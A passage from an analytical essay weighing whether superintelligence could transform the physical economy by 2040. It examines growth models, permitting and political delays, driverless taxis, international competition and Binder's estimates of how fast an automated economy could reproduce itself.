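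Bayesian Investor also goes too far in arguing that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The same post expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and σ would still determine how tightly an energy shortage held back everything else. Machines can ease that shortage by building more power stations, whereas nobody can produce more working-age adults by 2040.

Another objection is that the model doesn't let researchers concentrate on the task that is holding everything up, because each new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) points out that firms would have intense incentives to concentrate on that task. Jones's own reasoning supports the objection, since he stresses that weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns. A superintelligence that could design better robots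 would presumably start with the ones that could do the most valuable remaining work.

This seems a stronger reply than naming a date for good robots, because it identifies a mechanism that the model lacks. Still, large rewards don't guarantee quick success. Jones points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years since the breakthrough desert race of 2005, despite enormous incentives. How much superintelligence would have sped up that work depends on how much a lack of ideas, rather than a lack of testing, held the engineers back.

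Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a third way to perform a task, alongside people and ordinary machines. Firms could get more digital workers by investing in AI instead of waiting for the population to grow. That would remove the shortage of labour in programming or accounting, but a digital worker without a robot can't rewire a house. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

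Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, have built a model with more than one kind of research. Progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Against these two feedback loops stand diminishing returns, because good ideas become harder to find. Growth explodes if the loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus only 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. (In a growth model, a singularity is a date at which growth becomes infinite.)

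Jones and Tonetti also include a feedback loop, but they treat all ideas as one category and infer the speed of automation from history. Davidson and colleagues model software research separately, assume that AI takes it over completely, and let the benefits spread. The two models therefore make different assumptions about which research AI can do and how soon.

Nothing physical can grow infinitely fast, so the six years cannot be a forecast for factories or housing. Something the simulation omits would have to intervene first. Davidson and colleagues report that their result survives bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough, which implies that bottlenecks could overturn it if automation is slow. For example, The Gradient describes a laboratory where research consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does all the summarising, the next paper still has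 to wait for a person to do the pipetting.

### If machines can do every essential task

Growth has a ceiling only while people still have to do at least one essential task. When machines make everything free, s equals 1 and the weak-link formula has no upper limit. Even just short of that point, the gains are limited. At σ = 0.3, with the output of the other tasks held fixed, making 99% of the economy free multiplies output by about 7, and making 99.9% free multiplies it by about 19.

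Jones and Tonetti find that long-run growth also depends on whether people keep any tasks. If people always keep some, output ends up proportional to the amount and productivity of labour, and growth in income per person slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the economists assume people become more productive. If people keep none, output is proportional to physical capital, so machines can produce more machines without workers, and growth explodes. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automating research.

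A ceiling on the gain can also be too high to keep growth slow. If every displaced worker and machine moved into the last 1% of the economy, the maximum gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 720-fold instead of 7-fold. Jobs that only people will ever do would therefore keep growth slow until 2040 only if they account for a large part of today's costs or displaced workers have trouble moving into them.

It also matters which jobs machines cannot do. Dementia care and kindergarten teaching count towards GDP, and people may go on wanting other people to do them, but a factory that makes solar panels needs neither. Bayesian Investor accepts that some such work might resist automation, but says it won't include anything needed for "expanding Elon Musk's empire". The weak links that matter for how cities look in 2040 are the jobs between the mine and the finished building, such as rewiring a renovated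 house. If only people can do the rewiring, a shortage of electricians could hold up renovation even when the design, the cable and the delivery cost almost nothing.

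## Would laws, organisations and public opposition slow physical change?

A robot that could rewire a house would still need the owner to let it in, and in many countries a qualified person would have to certify the work. Delays like these come from people's rules and habits, so better machines don't automatically remove them. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base the best-known case for slow change on such delays. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades.

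### From the laboratory to daily use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to a changed economy into four stages, each with its own speed limit.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods, such as large language models | Limited computing power, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Developers turn the methods into products | Costly mistakes, and knowledge that organisations never write down |
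| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | The time it takes to learn a tool and change a routine |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through the economy | Reorganising firms and changing laws and norms |

The hospital-software company Epic ran into the second of these limits with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the condition. Developers find many such mistakes only by trying a product in real conditions. Where mistakes can kill people, companies and regulators let those trials expand only gradually.

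Many people can also use a technology without using it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Firms then have to reorganise around the tool, as factory owners did with electric motors. Because these slow stages come last, Narayanan and Kapoor think their conclusion would hold no matter how fast AI research became.

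Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, because people have always extended their abilities with tools, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent. They also think that on many tasks, such as forecasting elections, trained people are already close to the limit that chance imposes.

Narayanan applied the argument to self-improving AI in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. He thinks it possible that a company will soon announce an AI that built its own successor. But he points out that this could mean anything from an automated search for better settings to replacing the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose work improves AI. He expects near-term self-improvement to help with qualities that a computer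 can check, such as speed, and much less with creativity.

Narayanan also argues that self-improvement won't automatically lead to humanlike AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. His examples include clinical trials, unwritten professional knowledge and regulations that forbid useful applications. He expects people to remove enough of the economic obstacles over a couple of decades for AI to transform the economy, even if models never improve again.

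### How much survives if superintelligence arrives?

Steve Newman, who imagined the robots on Ceres, reviewed the original essay in *Lab vs. Life* and reduced it to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it departs from the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will keep supervising AI and won't sacrifice safety for faster results. Anyone who assumes that superintelligence arrives by 2030 has already rejected the prediction, so the argument then depends mostly on the choice.

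Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also decline to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. A couple of decades from 2026 ends after 2040, so their view is compatible with much of the reorganisation having already happened by 2040.

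Superintelligence would most weaken the parts of the argument about reliability and learning. Firms hesitate to use today's AI because it makes unpredictable mistakes and because staff need time to get used to it. A superintelligence would be better than the best professionals at avoiding such mistakes, and it could adapt to the firm rather than requiring the firm to adapt to it.

In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) defines AGI as a system that can found and run companies, learn new skills and use unfamiliar robots after very little practice. Such a system could interview staff, rewrite procedures and fill in forms itself. Byrnes has compared it to a skilled immigrant, who joins an economy without anyone redesigning it first.

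Byrnes's argument is a good reply to the claim that firms will take decades to learn how to use AI, but a much weaker one where the law decides who may do the work. A foreign surgeon can be excellent on the day she arrives and still wait years for a licence. A superintelligence would likewise need permission to do such work, however skilled it was.

New firms could avoid some of the delay because they have no old routines to change. Newman expects people with short timelines to point to nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation, and companies that disregard rules as Uber disregarded taxi laws. This seems right for software or engineering design, where an AI-run firm could take customers from older rivals within months. But Uber grew quickly because its drivers already owned cars and the cities already had roads. A new steelmaker needs a site, a power supply and several permits, and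 it can't build a steelworks without regulators noticing.

People disagree about how fast firms are adopting AI. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. At that pace, six percentage points a year, every firm would be using AI in about 13 years. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040* says instead that diffusion "is going extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks don't seem to exist in practice so far. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a firm counts as a user whether it has automated its accounts or occasionally asks a chatbot to draft a letter.

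### Permission to build

A developer who wants to build something large first needs the land. A railway or power line needs hundreds of adjoining plots, so a single unwilling owner can force a detour or a legal fight over compulsory purchase. Planning authorities then decide whether the site may be used as proposed. For many large projects, a public agency must also study the effects on wildlife, water and neighbours before it can approve them. A power plant or data centre also needs a grid connection, and the grid operator must first check whether the existing lines can carry the extra power.

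| Project | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| American project needing a full federal environmental review | Start of review to decision, 2010–2018 | 4.5 years on average |
| American power plant | Request for a grid connection to commercial operation, plants completed in 2023 | Nearly 5 years for a typical plant |
| Major infrastructure in England or Wales | Time to obtain consent, 2021 | 4.2 years, up from 2.6 in 2012 |

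These figures come from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Britain's National Infrastructure Commission. They are a few years old, and governments have been trying to bring them down. In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit for full environmental reviews, although agencies can extend it. The power-plant figure also includes construction, but approval can easily take longer than building. Developers proposed SunZia, a power line across New Mexico and Arizona, in 2006, and construction began in 2023.

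A superintelligence could write a thousand-page environmental review in an afternoon and could probably find a route that harmed fewer people and needed fewer permits. Other steps would be harder to speed up. In England, surveyors can generally watch for bats leaving a roof only between May and September. Members of the public need time to read a proposal and respond, and opponents can then go to court. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, studied American environmental cases that reached the appeal courts. It found that they ended, on average, more than four years after the review, even though the government won about 80% of them.

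AI will help the objectors too. A British service called Objector already sells AI-written planning objections for £45, and Narayanan said in Seoul that AI has made lawsuits much easier to file. If both sides can produce unlimited arguments at almost no cost, the pace of decisions will depend on how much time judges and planning committees have to consider them, unless the public also lets AI make the decisions.

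Slow approval would cause the most delay in a process where each factory helps to build the next. If superintelligence arrives at the start of 2030, approval takes four and a half years and construction takes three, the first new projects would open in mid-2037. A second round that drew on lessons from the first could not open before 2040. If approval took only six months, a third round would open by mid-2040. Slow approval would have less effect on the size of the first round, because thousands of projects could wait for approval at the same time.

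Safety certification adds another delay for new kinds of machine. The US Federal Aviation Administration typically takes between five and nine years to certify a new aircraft design, and some of that time goes to necessary testing. Liability can also slow a product that no regulator has to approve, because a company that might have to pay for a disaster needs an insurer or enough money to cover the damage itself. In the 1950s American power companies were unwilling to build nuclear plants while they faced that risk. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the companies' liability for an accident.

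Governments can quickly remove legal obstacles to building if they want to badly enough. Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its parliament passed a law that let officials skip environmental assessments for some terminals and shortened the time for objections, and the first terminal opened that December. Usual permitting times are therefore a poor guide to how long permits take in an emergency. But permitting could still take as long as usual in 2040 if most voters felt that superintelligence was already changing their lives too fast and wanted more say over new building.

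Data centres are an early test of this, because their developers are rich and in a hurry. Data Center Watch, a project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025. Residents complained about noise, water use and electricity bills. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a blocked one may move to another county, so the total is a better guide to the strength of opposition than to lost capacity.

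In August 2026 Texas, which had been one of the most welcoming states for data centres, paused grid approvals for them. By late 2025 large users had asked to connect more than 200 GW to the state's main grid, over twice its record demand, though many of those requests were speculative and developers often file the same project in several places. A pause can end within months, so it is weak evidence about 2040, but it makes it harder to argue that developers can always avoid delay by moving to a friendlier state.

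Some developers avoid the grid instead. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into one of the world's largest data centres in 122 days. It lacked grid power, so it used gas turbines, and ran many of them before it had air-pollution permits. Residents and civil-rights groups objected, and the county later approved 15 of the turbines. This is about as close as heavy industry has come to Uber's approach, and so far it has largely worked.

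### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have faced nearly all of these obstacles, and enough are now on the road to see which obstacles mattered most. Google's engineers began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009. The project became a company, Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and it began carrying the public in four more that month.

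Seventeen years after its first tests, Waymo had roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 100,000 light vehicles in the United States. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this progress with that of AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve through repeated practice and correction, but safety limits how much a company can expand from one round to the next.

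The resulting safety record is good. Waymo calculates that over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company made this comparison itself, although an academic journal published an earlier version covering 57 million miles. The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers cause only one or two per 100 million miles.

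The law does not explain most of the wait for driverless cars. Arizona welcomed them from 2015, with very few rules, but Waymo took five more years to offer the public rides there without a safety driver because the software was not ready. The cars still did not carry the public on freeways when Newman wrote his review in 2025, and Waymo added those journeys only that November. A superintelligence might have shortened this delay a great deal, depending on how much road testing it needed.

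Law and politics mattered more in other places, creating obstacles that better software would not remove. In February 2026 New York's governor withdrew a proposal to allow commercial driverless taxis outside New York City, saying it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers and transport unions had campaigned against it. Federal rules have also long limited each manufacturer to 2,500 exemptions a year for cars that lack required controls such as a steering wheel.

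Accidents can also close a market that was already open. In October 2023 a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's permits three weeks later. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Waymo, known for caution, outlasted both Cruise and Uber's more careless self-driving unit, and they believe safety contributed to commercial success. That is plausible, but they compare only four companies, and Waymo also had an unusually rich and patient owner.

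Waymo's growth so far can support very different forecasts for 2040. Its weekly rides roughly doubled between February 2025 and February 2026. If its fleet doubled every year from then on, it would reach about 49 million cars by early 2040, a sixth of the number of light vehicles in America today. If the fleet doubled every 18 months instead, it would have fewer than two million cars, or less than 1% of today's total. Either way, the roads would still pass the vehicle test for a materially similar 2040.

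### Could a country afford to hold back?

If the remaining obstacles are mostly choices, people can reverse them. In an interview with Moorhouse (2026) in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues that competition makes restraint unstable. In Binder's model, an automated economy doubles in about a year even under heavy regulation. If a country held back and grew at 3% a year, a rival whose economy doubled annually would overtake it in about three and a half years, even if the rival started at a tenth of the size.

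Military power makes the pressure stronger. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, another podcast episode, discusses the idea that twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. It also covers why authoritarian governments might do well in an industrial race, since they can take land and ignore objectors more easily. A democracy with a lead in AI could therefore still fall behind in building factories.

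This argument is strong if its growth rates are right, but they are assumptions. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood." *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a Technologik blog post, complains that people dismiss court cases, old computer systems and political resistance with a quick remark about "competitive pressures". Competition gives a government a reason to remove these obstacles, but the government still has to win the votes and the court cases.

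Nuclear power shows that countries can hold back an important technology for decades. Italy voted against it in 1987 and had shut all its reactors by 1990. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear plants in 2010 and closed the last of them in 2023, while neighbouring France kept nearly all its reactors. US power companies cancelled more than a hundred planned reactors because of rising costs, slower growth in demand and public opposition. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%.

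Germany did not fall behind France by giving up nuclear power. Germans still have higher average incomes than the French, and no German government fell because France had more reactors. But giving up nuclear power cost little compared with forgoing an economy that doubles every year. Germany could burn coal and gas, build wind turbines and import electricity. If a country spends 3% of its income on electricity and pays a third more for it, it loses only 1% of its income. Germany also had little reason to fear for its security, since American nuclear weapons protected it throughout.

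China's first railway is a better precedent for Binder's argument, because competition did eventually overcome official opposition. A British company opened a short line near Shanghai in 1876 without proper permission, and the following year Chinese officials bought it and tore it up. When China went to war with Japan in 1894, it had a few hundred kilometres of track, about a tenth as much as Japan. China lost, and the government then began to build railways in earnest, about 18 years after officials had torn up the first line.

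If a rival's economy doubled every year, a country would see much sooner than that how much it was losing by waiting. So the competition argument is more convincing once explosive growth has begun somewhere than as an explanation of how it begins. If every major country restricts automated industry at first, none falls behind, and each government can tell its voters that they lose little by being cautious. The joint American and Chinese delay in AI Futures Project's scenario depends on maintaining that situation, which would require each side to be able to check what the other was building.

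National competition also puts less pressure on individual towns. A government that feared a rival would need more factories, power stations and mines, but it could build them where there was space and leave most planning rules elsewhere unchanged. France built 58 of its reactors at 19 sites, and most French people use nuclear electricity without living near a nuclear power station.

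## How fast could an automated economy build more of itself?

If a country makes room for automated industry, growth depends on how quickly factories, power stations and robots can produce more of themselves. The fastest possible pace, with all output reinvested, is the self-reproduction growth rate. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to calculate it. Much of the case for an industrial explosion depends on this rate. In such an explosion, physical growth accelerates as automated factories and robots build more and better factories and robots.

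### An economy with one good

Imagine an economy that makes a single good and uses it both as raw material and as machinery. Production uses up half of each year's output. The stock of machinery is worth 0.6 of a year's output, and 8% of it wears out each year. If machines do all the work and nobody consumes anything, the rest of the output becomes new machinery. With u for the share used up, k for capital per unit of yearly output and d for depreciation, the growth rate is:

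g = (1 − u)/k − d = 0.5/0.6 − 0.08 ≈ 0.75 a year

This economy doubles in 0.693/0.75 years, or about 11 months, without any new inventions. Real economies grow far more slowly, largely because nobody can manufacture workers. If a country doubled its factories, it would have no one to run the new ones. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

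A shortage of workers isn't the whole explanation. China had plenty of workers to move into industry, yet it grew only roughly 10% a year in the 2000s. In round numbers, an economy would grow at about that rate if it invested 40% of GDP, had capital worth 2.7 years of GDP and lost 5% of that capital to wear each year (0.40/2.7 − 0.05). Investing all of GDP would have raised growth only to about 32%. In the one-good economy, GDP is the half of output that production doesn't use up, so capital is worth just 1.2 years of GDP. A real economy could manage with so little capital only by building mostly factories and machines, and very few homes, shops and offices.

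### Binder's calculation for the United States

Damon Binder, whose growth figures lie behind the argument that countries can't afford to hold back, replaces the single good with 398 sectors in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses American government tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other and what buildings and equipment it owns. He adds the public roads, water systems and power utilities that industry relies on. The condition for every sector to grow at the same rate is:

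x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each sector. Ax is what production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital that growth at rate g requires. The mix of sectors that allows the highest g is very different from today's. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

The result also depends on how many hours a week the machines run. In what Binder calls emergency use, factories operate around the clock, as in a war, with normal stops for maintenance and cooling. The theoretical maximum assumes that machines never stop. Binder starts from free labour, adds one cost at a time, and assumes no new technology beyond what replaces the workers.

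| Costs included so far | Growth per year at today's hours | In emergency use | With no stops | Doubling time in emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

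American methods are not unusually favourable. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for other rich countries and got rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, at today's hours. (He set aside higher figures for Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data.)

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. Working nearly all the time at $30 an hour, it would earn back its cost in six weeks. A computer server and its share of a data centre cost $425,000 and replace about 130 workers, which comes to roughly $3,300 per worker. That per-worker figure depends on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of ten thousand.

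If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth in emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and doubling takes 18 months. Binder claims in a later article that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with his own table. Posting as djbinder, he also conceded that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, though he expected them to fall quickly. At a thousand times the cost, replacing one worker would take $3.3 million of computing equipment.

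**Mining and energy.** In the next row of the table, mining needs twice as much capital for each unit extracted. Metals account for little of the slowdown, because iron is plentiful and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Copper itself is getting harder to mine. The ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today, and Binder expects the capital needed per tonne to rise another 40% by the time the economy has doubled.

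Oil is scarcer. People have extracted about half of the recoverable total, and 1.5 trillion barrels remain. Binder estimates that building an economy five times the present size with today's methods would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

Binder intends the doubled mining cost to cover a switch to cleaner power as well, but his separate calculations for fully electrified economies suggest that growth without burning much more coal and gas would be noticeably slower than the headline figures. Before construction lags and consumption, growth in emergency use is 0.45 a year with solar panels and four-hour batteries and 0.50 with nuclear plants, both at costs projected for 2030, compared with 0.79 for fossil fuels. If lags and consumption slowed the electrified economies in the same way as the main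 case, they would grow at about 0.20 to 0.23 a year and double in three to three and a half years.

**Construction lags.** A half-built factory produces nothing, and the faster the economy grows, the more that wait costs. If capital has to wait L years before it starts work, the one-good formula becomes:

(g + d) × k × e^(gL) = 1 − u

The extra factor appears because the economy grows by a factor of e^(gL) between when the capital is paid for and when it starts work. A half-year wait cuts growth in the one-good economy from 0.75 to 0.55. A two-year wait cuts it to 0.34, at which the economy still doubles every two years.

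Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders add materials gradually, so a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years. As an example of the best current practice, he cites Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which he says took 168 days. That was a flagship project with strong government backing, and a car factory is a poor guide to how long a nuclear plant or chip factory would take. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this example, because even with average waits of two years for structures and six months for equipment, growth falls only from 0.79 to 0.46 before the extra mining costs.

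These waits begin when materials are committed, so they leave out planning permission. Waiting for a permit ties up little steel or machinery, and it need not slow steady growth if developers apply far enough ahead. But at a growth rate of 0.59 and with approvals that take four and a half years, they would have to apply each year for 14 times as much capacity as they opened that year, and planning offices would have to judge projects meant for an economy that did not exist yet.

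**Consumption.** The last row of the table uses a standard economic formula for how much people should save:

growth = (maximum growth − discount rate) / η

The discount rate measures how much less people value consumption next year than consumption now, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Binder's results fit a discount rate of 10% a year and an η of 1.5. With those values, people would reinvest a little over half of what they could. His article gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half, which requires a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 a year. With all the other costs included, that rate falls between the rates for emergency use and for machines that never stop.

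Consumption slows growth more than any other item in the table and is the hardest to predict, because it depends on what the machines' owners want. They would reinvest more under military rivalry and less if they wanted mansions and private islands.

### Changing over from today's economy

An economy can grow at these rates only once it has the right mix of industries, and today's has too few machine-tool makers and too many shops. Binder's simplest account of the changeover starts with an automated sector that owns nothing. The rest of the economy spends a share s of GDP on equipment for it every year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. After t years, its capital is worth (s/g)(e^(gt) − 1) years of today's GDP. If capital in the existing economy is worth c years of GDP, total output has doubled once the automated sector has as much, which takes:

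t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s)

With g at 0.6 and c at 3, output doubles in 4.5 years if investors put in 13% of GDP, roughly what Americans now spend on buildings and equipment, and in 12.5 years if they put in only 0.1%. Binder's own figures are about 5 and 12 years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years because a sector that doubles every 14 months makes up the difference in seven doublings.

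The 0.1% case is less realistic than it looks. It comes to about $30 billion a year in the United States, and a single advanced chip factory can cost most of that. A sector that small could not own efficient steelworks, chip plants and machine-tool factories. It would have to buy from suppliers that still relied on human workers, and for the first few years it could grow only as fast as they could deliver.

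In a more detailed version with 71 sectors, Binder looks for the fastest changeover that never cuts anyone's consumption below today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them now. Energy takes longest, since it is already a large industry and new power plants need a lot of capital. Tearing down shops and offices for parts saves a few months at most.

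| Assumptions, in emergency use | Energy output doubles after | Quadruples after |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on reinvestment, no construction lag | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Half of GDP reinvested, half-year lag | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% of GDP reinvested, one-year lag | 6.7 years | More than 10 years |

Under the energy test for 2040, the world counts as transformed if energy per person reaches five times its 2026 level. In the middle case, energy output would pass five times its starting level in 2037 if full automation began at the start of 2030. If it began in 2035, output would reach only about two and a half times its starting level by 2040. Full automation would have to begin by about the end of 2032 to reach fivefold by 2040. In the slowest case, even a start in 2030 would be too late.

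The years in the table start when machines can do all the work, so they exclude the time people would need to develop capable robots or persuade the first investors.

### Better methods and cheaper power

Binder's main figures assume that robots would copy the way Americans made things in 2017. Engineers chose those methods for an economy in which labour was expensive and people had to be on site. Without human workers, companies could do without offices, canteens and payroll departments. Binder considers removing these the safest improvement. If construction lags have already been shortened, this change alone brings growth to 0.88 a year.

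Equipment could also be less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when investors earn 5% a year, but when the economy doubles every year, most of those years add little to the machine's value. Binder's estimates of how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of equipment came from the AI model Claude and were not based on measurements, so they deserve less weight.

Binder's most surprising source of faster growth is old technology. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed for each tonne of steel. Once robots make labour cheap, a mill with many workers and little equipment becomes more economical. When Binder let each of 97 comparable goods use the cheapest method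 from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and added the other improvements, growth reached 1.7 to 1.8 a year. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This is before subtracting consumption and assumes that regulatory approval takes no time.

New technology could speed up some sectors much more. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a solar power system to reproduce quickly rather than to last. An economy that runs on solar panels cannot grow faster than the panels generate the energy used to make them. Present panel systems take a year and a half to do this in his tables, which limits growth to about 0.64 a year.

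His alternative to glass panels is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over crops. Robots would unroll it across the ground and replace it after a year. Including iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Allowing for the factories that make it and supply-chain delays, he estimates that power supply could double every 16 days at best, or every 9 to 23 days across four designs.

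Some of the parts do not exist at commercial scale. The solar film uses perovskites, materials that still degrade quickly outdoors, and engineers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings of world energy supply, although seawater contains plenty of iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

Even if all of it worked, the economy as a whole would not double in 16 days. Binder calculates that completely free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. He says much less about how fast engineers could speed up production of complicated goods such as chips and robots, which he admits are harder to analyse from basic physics.

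### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages. First, before robots are good enough to run factories alone, AI directs human workers, perhaps watching through their phones and advising them from moment to moment. Next, robots run factories without people. Finally, nanotechnology uses very small machines to build things.

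The first stage matters a great deal for 2040 because it needs only intelligence and willing workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. They reach this figure by multiplying a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers who move into manual jobs.

This is probably much too high, partly because the estimate leaves out the machines the workers need. Suppose better and more numerous workers quadruple effective labour while equipment stays the same. If labour accounts for two-thirds of costs and the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment is 0.5, then under the weak-link formula output only doubles. The threefold gain from better management is also doubtful. Binder, using federal data, reports that a factory in the top tenth of its industry makes about 50% more from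 the same inputs than an average one, and that AI could close only about a third of the gap between the best and worst. That suggests a gain of little more than 10%. On these figures, output rises a little more than twofold instead of tenfold, which would still be extraordinary within a few years.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long robots would take to double in number for the first time. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Their page mistakenly gives both figures in billions instead of trillions.) If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. They expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less.

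The appendix also gives a second estimate. A $100,000 robot that works day and night, at twice an average worker's pace, could do the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, and so earn back its price in five months. New factories take longer to build and cost more than existing ones, which lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineering then shortens it to about one year. The appendix still concludes that the first doubling would take "a few years".

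Davidson and Hadshar's estimate agrees with Binder's doubling time of about a year, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. They credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and both calculations use American government data on capital. Their calculation also covers only manufacturing, while Binder's includes the mines and power plants that would have to grow with it.

They expect growth to speed up as experience makes robots cheaper. Judging by cost declines in other industries, the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The total would never exceed six years, so growth would reach its physical limits before then. If each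 step took five doublings, reaching those limits could take ten years.

The rate of learning therefore matters as much as the first doubling time, and the evidence for it is indirect. Costs in those industries fell over decades, while researchers elsewhere improved materials and electronics. Engineers with only a few months between doublings would have far less time to learn from each generation of machines.

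Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the eventual limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think machines that can build complicated things might eventually double in days or weeks. But an automated economy has to build its own mines and power supply, while rats don't have to build the farms that grow their food. Algae are a fairer comparison, since they grow from sunlight, water and minerals. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances. He expects nanotechnology that did those things to face many of the same material requirements as his solar film, and to double in weeks. Only machines that did everything locally might double in days.

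### Testing the assumptions

The most important assumption is full automation. Jones and Tonetti's slow forecasts come largely from tasks that people keep doing for decades, whereas Binder starts from the point when people no longer do any essential task. He argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple metal hooks. Binder concludes that adequate robot hands already exist and that robots lack good control. The examples show that skilled work is possible with crude hands, but they are weaker evidence about cost, because companies mostly used remote manipulators where a person couldn't go.

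Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But that requires that every displaced worker can do the remaining task. If only one in ten could, the workforce for that task would grow from 5% of all workers to 14.5%, and production could rise only about threefold. At Binder's rates, the economy would reach that limit in less than two years, although AI might have learned the task by then.

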